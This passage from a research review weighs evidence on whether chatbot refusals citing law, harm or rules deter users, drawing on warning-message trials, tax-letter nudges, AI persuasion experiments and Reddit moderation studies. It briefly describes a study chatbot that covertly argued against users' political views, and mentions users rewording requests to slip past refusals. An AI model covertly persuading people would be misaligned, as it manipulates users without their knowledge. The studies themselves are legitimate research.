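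The table combines the two papers. The odds ratios compare each message with no warning.

| Message | People | Tried to enter | Odds ratio for turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 73% | 1 |
| Harm to viewers | 74 | 51–62% | 1.7–2.6 |
| Harm to victims | 65 | 51–62% | 1.7–2.6 |
| Police tracing | 81 | 51% | 2.64 |
| Illegality | 99 | 48% | 2.99 |
| Police tracing with picture | 117 | 35% | 5.02 |
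| Offer of help | 120 | 40% | 4.06 |
| Offer of help with picture | 137 | 47% | 3.05 |

Of the people who saw the plain offer of help, 60% turned back, compared with 65% of those who saw the illustrated police warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A slightly higher share turned back after the offer than after either legal warning without a picture, but that difference could also be due to chance.

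The 2024 paper uses the same control group as the 2021 paper, so it is not an independent replication. *Online messages to reduce users’ engagement with child sexual abuse material*, a literature review by the team (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues), compares the police and help messages with a single group of 100 people who saw no warning, and refers readers to the 2021 paper for that group's results. The odds ratio of 4.06 in the 2024 paper is also consistent with a shared control group, since it matches 60/40 divided by 27/73. If those 100 people happened to be unusually keen to enter, every warning in both papers looks more effective than it is. Comparisons between two warnings don't depend on the control group, and they show no clear advantage for warnings about the law.

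Prichard and colleagues write in the review that the success of the help messages surprised them and that they had not settled on an explanation. Much of the effect may have come from the interruption. A full-screen message makes people stop, read and click again, and it suggests that somebody has noticed where they are going. No group saw a neutral notice, such as a message that they were leaving the fitness site, so the trials cannot separate the effect of the interruption from that of the words. All four warnings in the 2021 paper also mentioned performers who "may look younger", which could have put people off by itself.

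### A second decoy site

In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), the team repeated the method with a different offence and a new control group. The fake advert offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning carried the name of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, and read "It's a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18". One version was text only, and another added a short animation of a man uploading a picture and then being arrested.

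Without a warning, 60% of people tried to enter, compared with 43% of those shown the text and 38% of those shown the animation. The odds of trying to enter were 1.98 times as high without a warning as with the text (95% interval 1.2 to 3.2), and 2.45 times as high as with the animation (1.5 to 3.9). The two versions did not differ reliably. These results make it more credible that a legal warning deters more people than no warning. The trial had no harm-based or therapeutic message, so it does not show whether citing the law works better than giving other reasons.

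Of the 177 people who saw the warning, 79 left there and another 22 left at the landing page. Among those who continued to the landing page, 78% clicked "enter", compared with 64% of people who had arrived without a warning. The warning seems to have filtered out hesitant people and left a more determined group. People who saw a warning also had an extra chance to leave, which again makes it hard to attribute the departures to the wording alone.

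The warning concerned images of people who look under 18, but the advert asked for a picture of a woman. Prichard and colleagues suggest that the warning made some visitors wonder more generally whether the site was legal. If so, a legal warning can put people off things that it doesn't cover.

### A trial of rules, law and harm

In *Deterrent Effects of Warnings on User’s Behavior in Preventing Malicious Software Use*, Silic and Back directly compared all three kinds of reason, though for a very different decision. They put a free PDF editor online. When someone started it, the program showed one of three security warnings at random, or none, and let the user quit or continue.

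| Warning | Program starts | User quit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 10% |
| Using the program is against security policies | 229 | 34% |
| The program is illegal and its use is monitored | 216 | 44% |
| The program could damage the hard disk and erase all data | 143 | 63% |

The harm warning was clearly the most effective. The legal warning was more effective than the rule warning by 10 percentage points, but that difference is only just outside the range expected by chance, even if every program start came from a different person. The table counts starts, and one person could start the program many times. Users had also agreed to take part in research before seeing the warning, so some may have doubted that the danger was real.

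The harm described in this trial's warning was to the reader. Hearing that their own files are at risk gives people a selfish reason to stop, which hearing that an ex-partner is at risk doesn't. In deterrence theory, losing your files works much like a likely, immediate punishment, while prosecution for using a PDF editor is a remote prospect. The result therefore supports warning people about likely harm to themselves more than it supports harm-based reasons in general.

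How specific a warning is may also matter. Ross Anderson described a study with David Modic on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. People ignored a warning that a page "might harm your computer", but paid attention when it said the page would try to steal their bank and card details. A warning that something "may be illegal in some countries" is closer to the vague kind.

### Warnings on a live pornography site

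Researchers have also evaluated such warnings on a live site, Pornhub in the United Kingdom, in a project called reThink. From early 2021, people who searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse saw a message saying that the material was probably illegal and that children had suffered harm. It also pointed them to Stop It Now, a confidential support service. From March 2022, they also saw a chatbot with scripted replies alongside the message. Because the warning combined a legal reason, a harm-based reason and an offer of help, nobody can say which of them had an effect.

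*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counted about 4.4 million warnings up to August 2023. Detailed records were available for one year, in which 2.18 million sessions triggered at least one warning. Almost 82% of these sessions triggered only one, and the evaluation calls this group "desist". It contrasts them with a "persist" group of 5,637 sessions in which people kept searching for abuse material despite repeated warnings.

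The 82% figure is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks. A session belongs to a browser, so a person who switched devices or opened a private window would start a new one. Some of the trigger terms were ambiguous ("young teen", for example), and a person who typed one without meaning to look for children might not have typed another even without a warning. Most importantly, the data begin in July 2021, months after the warnings started, so there is no baseline for how many people would have searched only once without them.

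Changes over time are a little more informative. The share of UK searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022, after the chatbot's launch. It rose to 0.088% in July 2023, when the operators had temporarily switched the chatbot off. This suggests that the chatbot deterred some searches that the written warning alone did not. However, the comparison uses single months a year apart, and the operators had reworded the warning twice shortly before July 2023.

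Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge that searches may also have dropped because some users concluded that Pornhub did not have the material and tried another site. People whose session began with a search that triggered the warning usually stayed and watched other videos, but what they did afterwards is unknown.

reThink resembles a chatbot refusal more than the decoy sites do in one respect, because users did not get what they had searched for. Many who typed messages to the chatbot were frustrated about the missing results or insisted that they had done nothing wrong. One wrote that they had searched for "child" by accident. The support service identified 68 contacts that reThink had probably prompted. Some callers panicked about going to jail after seeing a single warning. Others got angry when staff couldn't remove the warning. A legal warning can evidently frighten people who meant no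 harm and only irritate others.

The effect also faded. Requests for help through the chatbot fell faster than the number of sessions, and the evaluators place the steepest decline after the first three months. The same people may have kept seeing the same message and stopped reading it. Varying the message might help. *Preventive Pathways*, Protect Children's large study of similar warnings, found that even small design changes can matter at scale.

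### Warnings to high-risk users

*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a trial that followed more than 24,000 high-risk players for months and had a control group, which reThink lacked. The trial ran on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people chat through avatars and most players are young women. A machine-learning model estimated which players were likely to break the app's rules in ways linked to sexual grooming, such as asking for photos or a meeting, or to be targeted by someone who did. For four and a half months in 2022, the app sent a message to up to 200 of the riskiest players a day in one half of the player base, while equally risky players in the other half got nothing.

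The message told players that they played like people who had run into trouble. It repeated three rules: don't share or ask for contact details, don't arrange to meet and don't send pictures of yourself. It also said that an algorithm had selected the recipients, which suggested that the app was monitoring them. It did not mention the law, so this is evidence about rules and monitoring.

Among women, violations were 22% lower than in the control group during the first two weeks and still 14% lower in weeks nine to twelve. Among men, they were 11% lower at first, which could be chance, and later estimates were close to zero or inconsistent. Players who got the message used the app on as many days as the others over the next two weeks, so it doesn't seem to have driven them away. Repeating the message helped less. Women who received it twice broke fewer rules for four weeks, but there was no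 reliable effect on those who received it three times.

The players who break these rules include victims, such as a girl who sends a picture because someone has pressured her. The improvement among women may therefore come largely from potential victims who became more careful, and women who got the message also used the app a little less at night. Takano and colleagues point out that predators are more often men, the group in which they found no significant effect. They conclude that an indirect hint of monitoring may not be enough to stop likely offenders. The message had to suit potential victims as well, so a blunter warning might have had more effect.

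### Warnings to people who are already breaking the law

Computer intruders are a harder test, since they have already committed an offence by the time they read the warning. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), Maimon, Alper and colleagues set up computers for intruders to break into and displayed a warning banner on some of them. The two experiments lasted 131 days and six months, according to *David Maimon*, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's profile of the lead researcher. The banner did not make intruders leave at once, but it shortened their visits.

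An offender who won't give up may still respond to a threat by offending less often, for less time or less seriously, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. Similarly, a chatbot user might make two attempts to get around a refusal instead of ten, or settle for less dangerous details. A study that recorded only whether users tried again would not detect this.

### From a warning to a refusal

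Most of these warnings let visitors continue, and a warning worked if the visitor chose not to. An AI refusal has already withheld help, so a legal reason can only influence whether the user tries another way to get it or goes ahead without it. The decoy trials did not track what people did after they responded to the warning. Someone who turned back from Just Barely Legal may have opened a similar site a minute later, and the trial would have counted them as a success.

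The trials compared a warning with no interruption at all, but a legal reason in a chatbot should be compared with a bare refusal. A bare refusal already makes the user stop, shows that the provider won't help, and removes the excuse that the site wouldn't allow anything wrong. If these effects account for much of what the warnings achieved, adding a legal reason to a refusal would do less than the 25-point drop in the decoy trial suggests.

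It is also harder for a chatbot to convince people that they will be caught. Looking for child sexual abuse material online can be a crime in itself, and people know that police trace it. In the example of the ex-partner's email account, the crime would happen later, where the chatbot provider can't see it. A user who reads "You could face prosecution" learns about the law but has little reason to expect to get caught. A provider could add that it keeps records of conversations or reports some of them to the police, if that is true. A determined user might then switch to a chatbot that keeps no records, much as the man in the interviews avoided sites that took payment.

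For a legal warning to work, users must also believe it. Prichard and colleagues cite a study in which teenagers rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did, perhaps because the teenagers knew enough about technology to doubt it. Chatbot users can see for themselves whether anything happens, and someone who has read twenty legal warnings with no consequences has good reason to ignore the next one. Repetition weakened the message on Pigg Party and may have done so on Pornhub, and a chatbot can refuse the same person several times in an afternoon.

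Most of the evidence concerns sexual material and offences close to child abuse, where exposure would be ruinous even without a conviction. The decoy trials also recruited mainly young Australian men. Asking for help to copy a film or pick a lock carries far less shame, and the user may already know the law or live in a country where the act is legal. Warnings could have less effect on such requests, but no trial has measured this.

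Finally, the pornography in the main decoy trial was supposed to be legal. The researchers used it as a stand-in for abuse material and counted everyone who turned back as a success, even though the warning had put those people off something lawful. For a chatbot, discouraging lawful behavior would often be a failure. A user who needs their own tax papers from an email account they share with an ex-partner might read about prosecution and give up on something they have every right to do.

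## Do appeals to harm and conscience change what people do?

Appeals to conscience usually change what only a few people do. In trials of tax letters, a moral appeal got one or two more people in a hundred to comply than a neutral reminder did. Conversations with AI have had much larger effects on opinions and on small acts such as signing a petition. However, the people in those studies had agreed to talk, whereas someone who has just been refused came for something else. The decoy-site trial tested harm warnings on people who wanted to go ahead, but its warnings were too vague and its groups too small to settle the question.

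### Informing, reminding and judging

Suppose a model refuses to help a user get into an ex-partner's email account and explains the harm. It can tell the user something they didn't know, such as that an inbox can reveal the new address of someone hiding after leaving a violent relationship. It can remind the user of a value they already hold: "You would probably hate it if someone read your private messages." Or it can judge the user by calling the request a shameful invasion of privacy.

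Informing a user can work only if they don't already know the fact. Reminding works on people who hold the value but aren't thinking about it, perhaps because they are angry. A judgement can work only if the user cares what the model thinks of them or comes to agree with the judgement.

In *Nudging tax compliance*, Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa (2026) add conscience to the standard model of deterrence. In the terms of the earlier formula, a person commits an offence if

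*B* > *p* × *S* + *k* × *g*

where *g* is the discomfort of doing something the person thinks is wrong, and *k* is how strongly a message brings that discomfort to mind. A reminder raises *k*. Their model doesn't cover new facts about a victim, but these would raise *g*. A judgement adds a further cost, someone's disapproval, which may be small when that someone is a chatbot.

On this reasoning, information and reminders should work best on an undecided user, because a small change on the right-hand side can tip the decision. Neither should have much effect on a determined user, and for a stalker the ex-partner's fear may be part of *B*, so describing it could make the act more attractive. Curious and wrongly flagged users aren't about to hurt anyone, so a reminder is no use to them and a judgement is mistaken. Judging any of these users can also provoke resistance.

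### Moral appeals in tax letters

Tax offices have run the largest set of experiments on moral appeals and threats. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 270 estimates from 53 papers in its main sample. In each trial, a tax authority randomly assigned people or firms different messages, mostly letters, and then checked who filed or paid.

The letters fall into three broad groups. A reminder gives the deadline in neutral language. A deterrence letter mentions audits or penalties. A moral letter may explain what taxes pay for, point out that most people pay ("Nine out of ten people pay their taxes on time") or appeal to fairness and duty. The Swiss commune of Trimbach came close to giving a harm-based reason when it wrote that its 6,226 inhabitants "would suffer greatly" without these taxes.

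| Message | Added effect (percentage points) | Share who comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25% |
| Reminder | 2.7 | 27.7% |
| Reminder with moral or other non-threatening content | a further 1.4 | 29.1% |
| Reminder with deterrence | a further 3.2 | 30.9% |

Some trials compared a moral letter with no letter, which measures the effect of hearing from the tax office plus the effect of the moral content. Others compared it with a neutral reminder, which measures the effect of the moral content alone. Antinyan and Asatryan used this difference to separate the two effects. The 1.4 points are the more useful figure for refusals, because a bare refusal, like a reminder, is already a message. The final version (Asatryan and Antinyan 2024, *The Economic Journal*) has the same headline figures.

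The evidence for the 1.4-point effect is fairly weak. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.2 to 2.6 points, and in several of the paper's alternative analyses the effect is not distinguishable from zero. The category is also broad, and about a third of its estimates come from letters with no clear moral content, such as instructions on how to file. When Antinyan and Asatryan split up the category, letters about public services, other people's behaviour and moral duty all did 2 to 3 points worse than deterrence letters in the same papers, and none clearly did better than the others.

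An earlier version of the analysis, *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2020), covered 45 trials and found that moral appeals were on average no more effective than a neutral letter. Deterrence letters did 1.5 to 2.5 points better than the rest. The later version, which covers more trials, found a consistent gap of 1.8 points and a small effect from moral appeals.

All kinds of letter had less effect over time. Effects measured more than two months after the message were about 1.4 points smaller than those measured earlier, though the difference was only marginally significant. Few trials followed people for long or sent the same message repeatedly, so the analysis can't show how people respond to a moral appeal they read every week.

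Antinyan and Asatryan also found signs that researchers had reported their results selectively. Imprecise estimates should scatter in both directions, but these lean towards positive effects. Among results close to a threshold for statistical significance, more than 60% fell just on the significant side, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. They cite DellaVigna and Linos, who found that trials run by government "nudge units" had about a sixth of the effect of published academic trials, largely because of selective publication. Antinyan and Asatryan doubt that such bias explains the differences between types of letter, but even a small bias could account for an effect of 1.4 points.

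Tax letters probably work better than AI refusals would. The sender knows the reader's name and can audit them, so even a friendly moral letter may feel like a hint that someone is watching. Many recipients had also just forgotten to pay, whereas people who ask how to break into an email account don't need a reminder. More than half of the estimates come from people who were already late, and letters worked 2.7 points better on them.

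### A message with nothing in it

In a laboratory, researchers can rule out forgetting. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues had 192 students in Rome play 32 rounds of a tax game. In each round, they received an income and had to enter how much of it to declare. If an audit found that they had hidden income, they paid the tax they owed plus a penalty of 66% of that tax.

In some rounds, a random half of the students received a short message, and everyone knew that the chance of an audit was 50% with or without it. Of those who received it, 47% hid some income, compared with 63% of those who didn't. In other rounds, the message meant that the recipient's chance of an audit had gone up to 75%. Of those recipients, 31% hid income, compared with 38% in rounds where everyone faced the same 75% risk and nobody got a message. That difference could be due to chance. Raising the risk itself had a far larger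 effect. In rounds without messages, raising the chance of an audit from 25% to 75% cut the share who hid income from 79% to 38%.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues think that the empty message drew attention to the obligation or to social norms. They didn't measure either, and students may have taken the message as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Only a few euros were at stake, too. Still, a message with no argument, victim or appeal to fairness reduced cheating by 16 points. When a harm-based refusal discourages someone, part of the effect may likewise come from receiving any message at all.

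Among people who still cheated, the reminder had no detectable effect on how much income they hid, once the researchers had adjusted for other factors. It seems to have stopped some people who were close to being honest without affecting committed cheats, which fits the expectation that reminders help with undecided users but not determined ones.

### A prevention message that only lowered people's mood

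Facts and personal stories about a serious harm can also have almost no effect. *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention* (Westfal and von Heyden, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 2,019 adults in Spain and Portugal to one of four messages. Three groups watched an 18-second video of a man slamming his laptop shut when his partner interrupts him viewing abuse material. One of these groups then read facts about the crime and about therapy. The other two read a quotation from "Luis", a therapy client, who described his relief at talking to someone in one version and said therapy was helping him never to offend in the other. The control group watched a neutral video and read about diabetes.

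All three prevention messages made people feel worse. On a scale from 0 to 361, average mood fell from 182 to 146 in the group that read the facts and rose from 185 to 198 in the control group. The messages made no meaningful difference to stigma, knowledge about therapy, interest in the subject or intention to visit a help website.

The trial mostly measured attitudes and intentions. Its only measure of behaviour was a question, three to four weeks later, about whether people had visited the help website. Of the 1,115 who gave usable answers, 74 said they had, and the groups did not differ reliably. Westfal and von Heyden wanted to study the general public, so they excluded anyone who reported a sexual interest in children or had used abuse material. The trial therefore did not test the people whose conduct matters most. Many participants also had little room to change, since they already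 rated the danger to children at about 6.5 out of 7. Still, the trial gives reason not to treat an emotional reaction as a sign that a message works. A vivid description of the ex-partner's fear could upset a reader without having any other effect.

### Does a conversation do better than a notice?

Unlike a letter sent to thousands of people, a chatbot can respond to what a particular person has said. This seems to matter most when the person holds a mistaken belief. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in two experiments. Later trials have found smaller effects, averaging 0.45 across nine of them, but that is still large for a single conversation about a belief that many researchers had thought almost impossible to change with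 evidence.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two more experiments for *Just the Facts*, with 2,193 American adults, to find out why the conversations work. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. A model turned this into a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation. The results include only people whose first rating was 50 or above.

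The researchers then removed one possible cause at a time. The effect held up when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or instructed the model to inform rather than persuade. It also held up when they replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's own reasons. It weakened substantially only when the model had to persuade without facts or arguments, though the model still told people that the theory was false.

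Most of the groups in the first experiment had about 130 people, enough to detect a drop of half in the effect but not a small drop. Even so, the results suggest that informing someone works better than merely contradicting them, and that a refusal could have this kind of effect without a long discussion if it contained a fact relevant to the user's reasons.

The participants in these experiments had written out what they believed and why, but a refused user rarely gives the model those reasons. A request for help with an email account may be one sentence long. If the user thinks the ex-partner is hiding money and that the inbox will prove it, a model could point out that there are lawful ways to obtain financial records. But a user who is jealous and wants to read the messages may not hold any false belief that the model could correct.

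### Changed opinions and changed conduct

People can change their minds without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI model about either a real petition, on a topic such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, or something neutral. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

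The persuasive conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, how much the conversations raised support for a petition was almost unrelated to how much they raised signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. When the researchers told models to focus on information about the issue, support rose by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 under other instructions, but signatures rose by about the same amount (12 and 13 points).

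The second experiment compared eight strategies, and information about the issue produced the fewest extra signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan how they would act produced 21.2, and a mixture of all the strategies produced 23.7. The differences are modest, and with only eight strategies a real link between attitudes and actions would be easy to miss. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did, which also suggests that changing opinions and prompting action work differently.

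Informing users may have a different effect from reminding them of what they already believe. Facts may convince someone that reading an ex-partner's email is wrong without stopping them from doing it. Someone who already thinks it is wrong may need only a reminder to act on that belief. A study that asked users only whether a refusal had convinced them would not show whether it changed what they did.

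Concrete facts about consequences may still affect conduct. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people talk to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, to an AI about a neutral topic. They then gave each person a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve. A harm-based reason is similar, but explains how one person's act would hurt somebody else rather than help them.

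Compared with the control group, people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more and people who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. Since Claude used only this one strategy, we can't tell from the experiment whether the facts made the difference. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants another £1, and neither kind of conversation still had a detectable effect. In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A refusal might need to work for only an evening if the user is angry and will have calmed down by morning, but a stalker's interest can last for months.

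Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are also easy, and most people think well of them. A refused user would have to give up something they want. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can talk people out of an act they asked it to help with.

### Willing listeners and refused users

People in persuasion experiments agree to a conversation and get paid to finish it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much these conditions matter. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive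 conversation about the same policy.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on the policy, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

One reason for the gap is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw the policy mentioned. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also brief asides in conversations about something else, with a median of 54 words, while the open conversation had 212 words on the policy.

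A refusal falls between these two cases. The user has brought up the subject, so the model doesn't have to wait for an opening, and it can be open about its reasons. However, a sentence or two about harm is closer in length to the asides, and the user didn't come for a discussion. The results support being open about the attempt, as does the finding by Costello and colleagues that people changed their minds even when they knew this was the aim. (Whether a model ought to attempt it is a separate question.)

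Persuasion can also drive users away. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues found no clear drop in actual use during the study, but they were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. Refused users have no such reason to stay, and if they leave for a more permissive chatbot, the refusal will only have moved the harm elsewhere.

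Most refused users wouldn't stay for a conversation. In the chat logs that Kireyev analysed, users continued after only 14% of refusals. If a conversation about harm could change what 20% of those users did, which is about the size of the effects on petitions and donations, it would change the outcome of about 3% of refusals (0.14 × 0.20 = 0.028). That estimate is probably too high, because most of the users who continued were still trying to get the content.

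## Does citing the rules win compliance?

Citing rules increases compliance when the rules show people how to get what they came for. The best evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run thousands of discussion communities. General references to terms or policies have much less effect, and "My guidelines don't allow this" is closer to those than to the rule notices that worked. Nobody has tested either approach in chatbot refusals.

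### Why people obey rules they dislike

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey rules largely because they see the authority behind them as legitimate, meaning that it has a right to their obedience. Legitimacy depends in turn on procedural justice, which is how fairly the authority makes and applies its rules. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, list four things people look for:

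- **Voice:** they can explain their situation and give their view.
- **Neutrality:** the authority applies its rules consistently, without bias, and explains them.
- **Respect:** it treats people courteously.
- **Trust:** it seems to care sincerely about their needs.

People accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the procedure behind it was fair. This matters for refusals because someone who accepts a rule as legitimate may follow it even where the provider can't see them.

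Katsaros and colleagues also explain why this may not work for a private company. Fair treatment matters to people partly because it shows they belong to a group that values them. When they deal with outsiders, they care more about the outcome. A state has a standing that a company lacks, and people who use a chatbot alone may not feel part of any community.

In the email example, the rule-based refusal was that the model's guidelines don't allow it to help get into someone else's account. That reply is civil and implies that anyone else would get the same answer, so it conveys some respect and neutrality. But it leaves out who made the rule, what it is for and where to read it. It also doesn't include a question about whether the couple shared the account, or explain what the user can do if the model has misunderstood. Users can always object, but nothing in the refusal suggests that objecting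 could make a difference.

Inconsistent refusals can undermine even the impression of neutrality. In the logs that Kireyev analysed, GPT-4 Turbo refused one prompt nine times and answered it the tenth time. A user who regenerates a refusal and gets the content learns that the model doesn't apply its rule consistently.

Standard wording can also make people feel that nobody has listened. The title of Ma and Kou (2022), *Defaulting to Boilerplate Answers, they Didn't Engage in a Genuine Conversation*, comes from a complaint about how YouTube treats video creators. A chatbot could give users a chance to be heard by adding, "If you share this account, tell me and I can help you recover your access." That would help a wrongly flagged user, though a determined user could lie.

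### Rules that people see before they post

*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports a randomised trial in r/science, Reddit's large science community. Over 29 days, software put a notice at the top of some of the 2,190 discussions in the trial. Moderators decided which comments to remove without knowing which discussions had the notice. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and included the line "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion."

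Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of complying with the rules. The notice raised that by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of comments from newcomers by 70%, which changes what the first result means:

1. Suppose newcomers post 100 comments without the notice. About 52 comply and 48 break the rules.
2. With the notice, they post 170 comments, of which about 61% comply.
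3. That makes roughly 104 comments that comply and 66 that break the rules.

The share of rule-breaking comments falls, but their number rises by about 40%. This estimate is rough because it combines two averages, but Matias also warns that the total number of removed comments may have gone up. The notice certainly caused the change in the discussions, but it may have done so by attracting newcomers who would have followed the rules anyway, rather than by changing anyone's behaviour. Similarly, a polite rule-based refusal could lower the share of follow-up messages that try to get around it, but encourage so many people to continue that the number of attempts rises.

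A larger experiment tested more specific guidance. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a Reddit feature that checks a post while the user writes it. If the draft breaks one of the community's rules, such as r/AskReddit's rule that titles must end with a question mark, a message explains the problem, and moderators can also block the post until the user fixes it. The researchers randomly gave or denied the feature to 97,616 users in 33 communities and followed each user for 28 days.

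Users who had the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Reddit's automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer of their posts. The feature caused these effects, but it combined a message with a block, so the wording alone may have achieved less. It didn't make users more active in the community and may have made them slightly less active.

Human moderators removed about as many posts as before. One possible reason is that the feature looks for patterns in the text, much as the automatic filter does, so a user who fixes the pattern gets past both. Posts that the filter would once have caught may then reach a human, who removes them. The experiment can't show how often this happened. Chatbots carry a similar risk, because someone who learns which words triggered a refusal may reword the request without changing what they plan to do.

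General reminders about good behaviour have done worse. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024), 4,081 people used a simulated social media feed. As they entered, some saw a message about what other people do, what people ought to do or what they themselves thought was right. Others saw a message meant to calm them, encourage reflection or empathy, or remind them of their reputation. None of the seven messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts.

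The notices that worked were for Reddit users, who want their posts to stay up and can achieve that by following the rules. Users who receive a refusal often can't get what they want that way. In the email example, a user who wants to read an ex-partner's messages can't do so within the rule, but the wrongly flagged user can still get what they want because there is a legitimate way to recover a shared account. Citing a rule may therefore be most useful to the people who were least likely to cause harm.

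### Explanations after a removal

A person whose post has just been removed is more like a refused user. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from human moderators.

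This is a correlation, and moderators choose whom to explain removals to. In a 2019 discussion of the paper on the forum MetaFilter, a moderator of two communities described explaining removals selectively, partly because it is draining to deal with people who argue every decision. Another commenter asked whether moderators simply explain when they sense it will go well. If they do, the users who received explanations may have been more cooperative from the start.

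Other studies of Reddit share this weakness. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes Shan and Qiu's analysis of about 10,000 Reddit users. After a removal, users broke fewer rules, and the association was stronger when they had received an explanation or guidelines. In a survey by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, users who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again, though being willing to post again is different from being willing to follow the rules.

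Explanations on Reddit are often public, so they might also teach other users. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, compared users who had commented in a discussion where a removal explanation was posted with similar users who hadn't. The bystanders went on to post more, but the quality of their posts didn't significantly improve. Chatbot refusals are private, so no bystanders see them.

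Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million moderation notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They gave each user a score from 0 to 1 for self-censorship (*s*), which means posting far less afterwards, and another for resistance (*r*), which means that moderators keep acting against the user at an unusually high rate. They then calculated:

compliance = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*)

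By this definition, a user complies if they keep posting and don't get into trouble again. Someone who has learned to disguise forbidden content would also count.

Compliance was higher after notices from bots than after notices from humans, by 0.045 when moderators used their own accounts and by 0.078 when they used a shared account that represents the whole moderation team. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an automated notice feels less like a personal judgement, while a shared account makes an appeal seem impossible. If they are right, a chatbot citing a rule could benefit from being impersonal, as long as the user still has a way to object.

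However, bots also deal with easier cases. More than half of their notices concerned account problems, compared with about 15% of those from individual moderators. Users can solve some of these problems, such as having an account that is too new, by waiting. The gap persisted within each type of violation and was widest for harmful or illegal content, but the types are broad, and bots may catch the more obvious cases within each.

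Messages that included detailed reasons were associated with less resistance when the problem was formatting, but more resistance when it was the user's account. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasons help when a rule is clear and the user can correct the mistake. For harmful or illegal content, longer messages were associated with more resistance, although moderators may write more to people who have behaved worse.

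Tyler and colleagues have stronger evidence from Facebook. They sent a message stressing the fairness of the platform's procedures to a random selection of users whose posts had broken the rules, and compared them with users who got no message. Katsaros and colleagues summarise the result: users who learned about the rules in the week after a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. The message caused the difference, but the effect may not be due to fairness. Simply hearing from the authority could account for part of it, as in the Rome tax game, where an empty message reduced cheating.

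Katsaros and colleagues surveyed 10,487 Twitter users who had recently broken the platform's rules and tracked their violations for the next 90 days. Those who felt Twitter had treated them more fairly broke fewer rules later, even after the researchers adjusted for past violations. But the association was tiny, with a coefficient of −0.05. If that is a standardised coefficient, perceived fairness explains well under 1% of the variation in later violations. People who like the platform might also both rate it as fair and behave better, whatever Twitter tells them.

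Respondents' overall sense of fairness depended more on features such as transparency and respect than on whether they agreed with the decision. But research on moderation by contractors, algorithms, experts and juries found that agreement with the decision contributed more to perceived legitimacy than the process did. This conflict matters a great deal for chatbots because refused users usually disagree with the decision.

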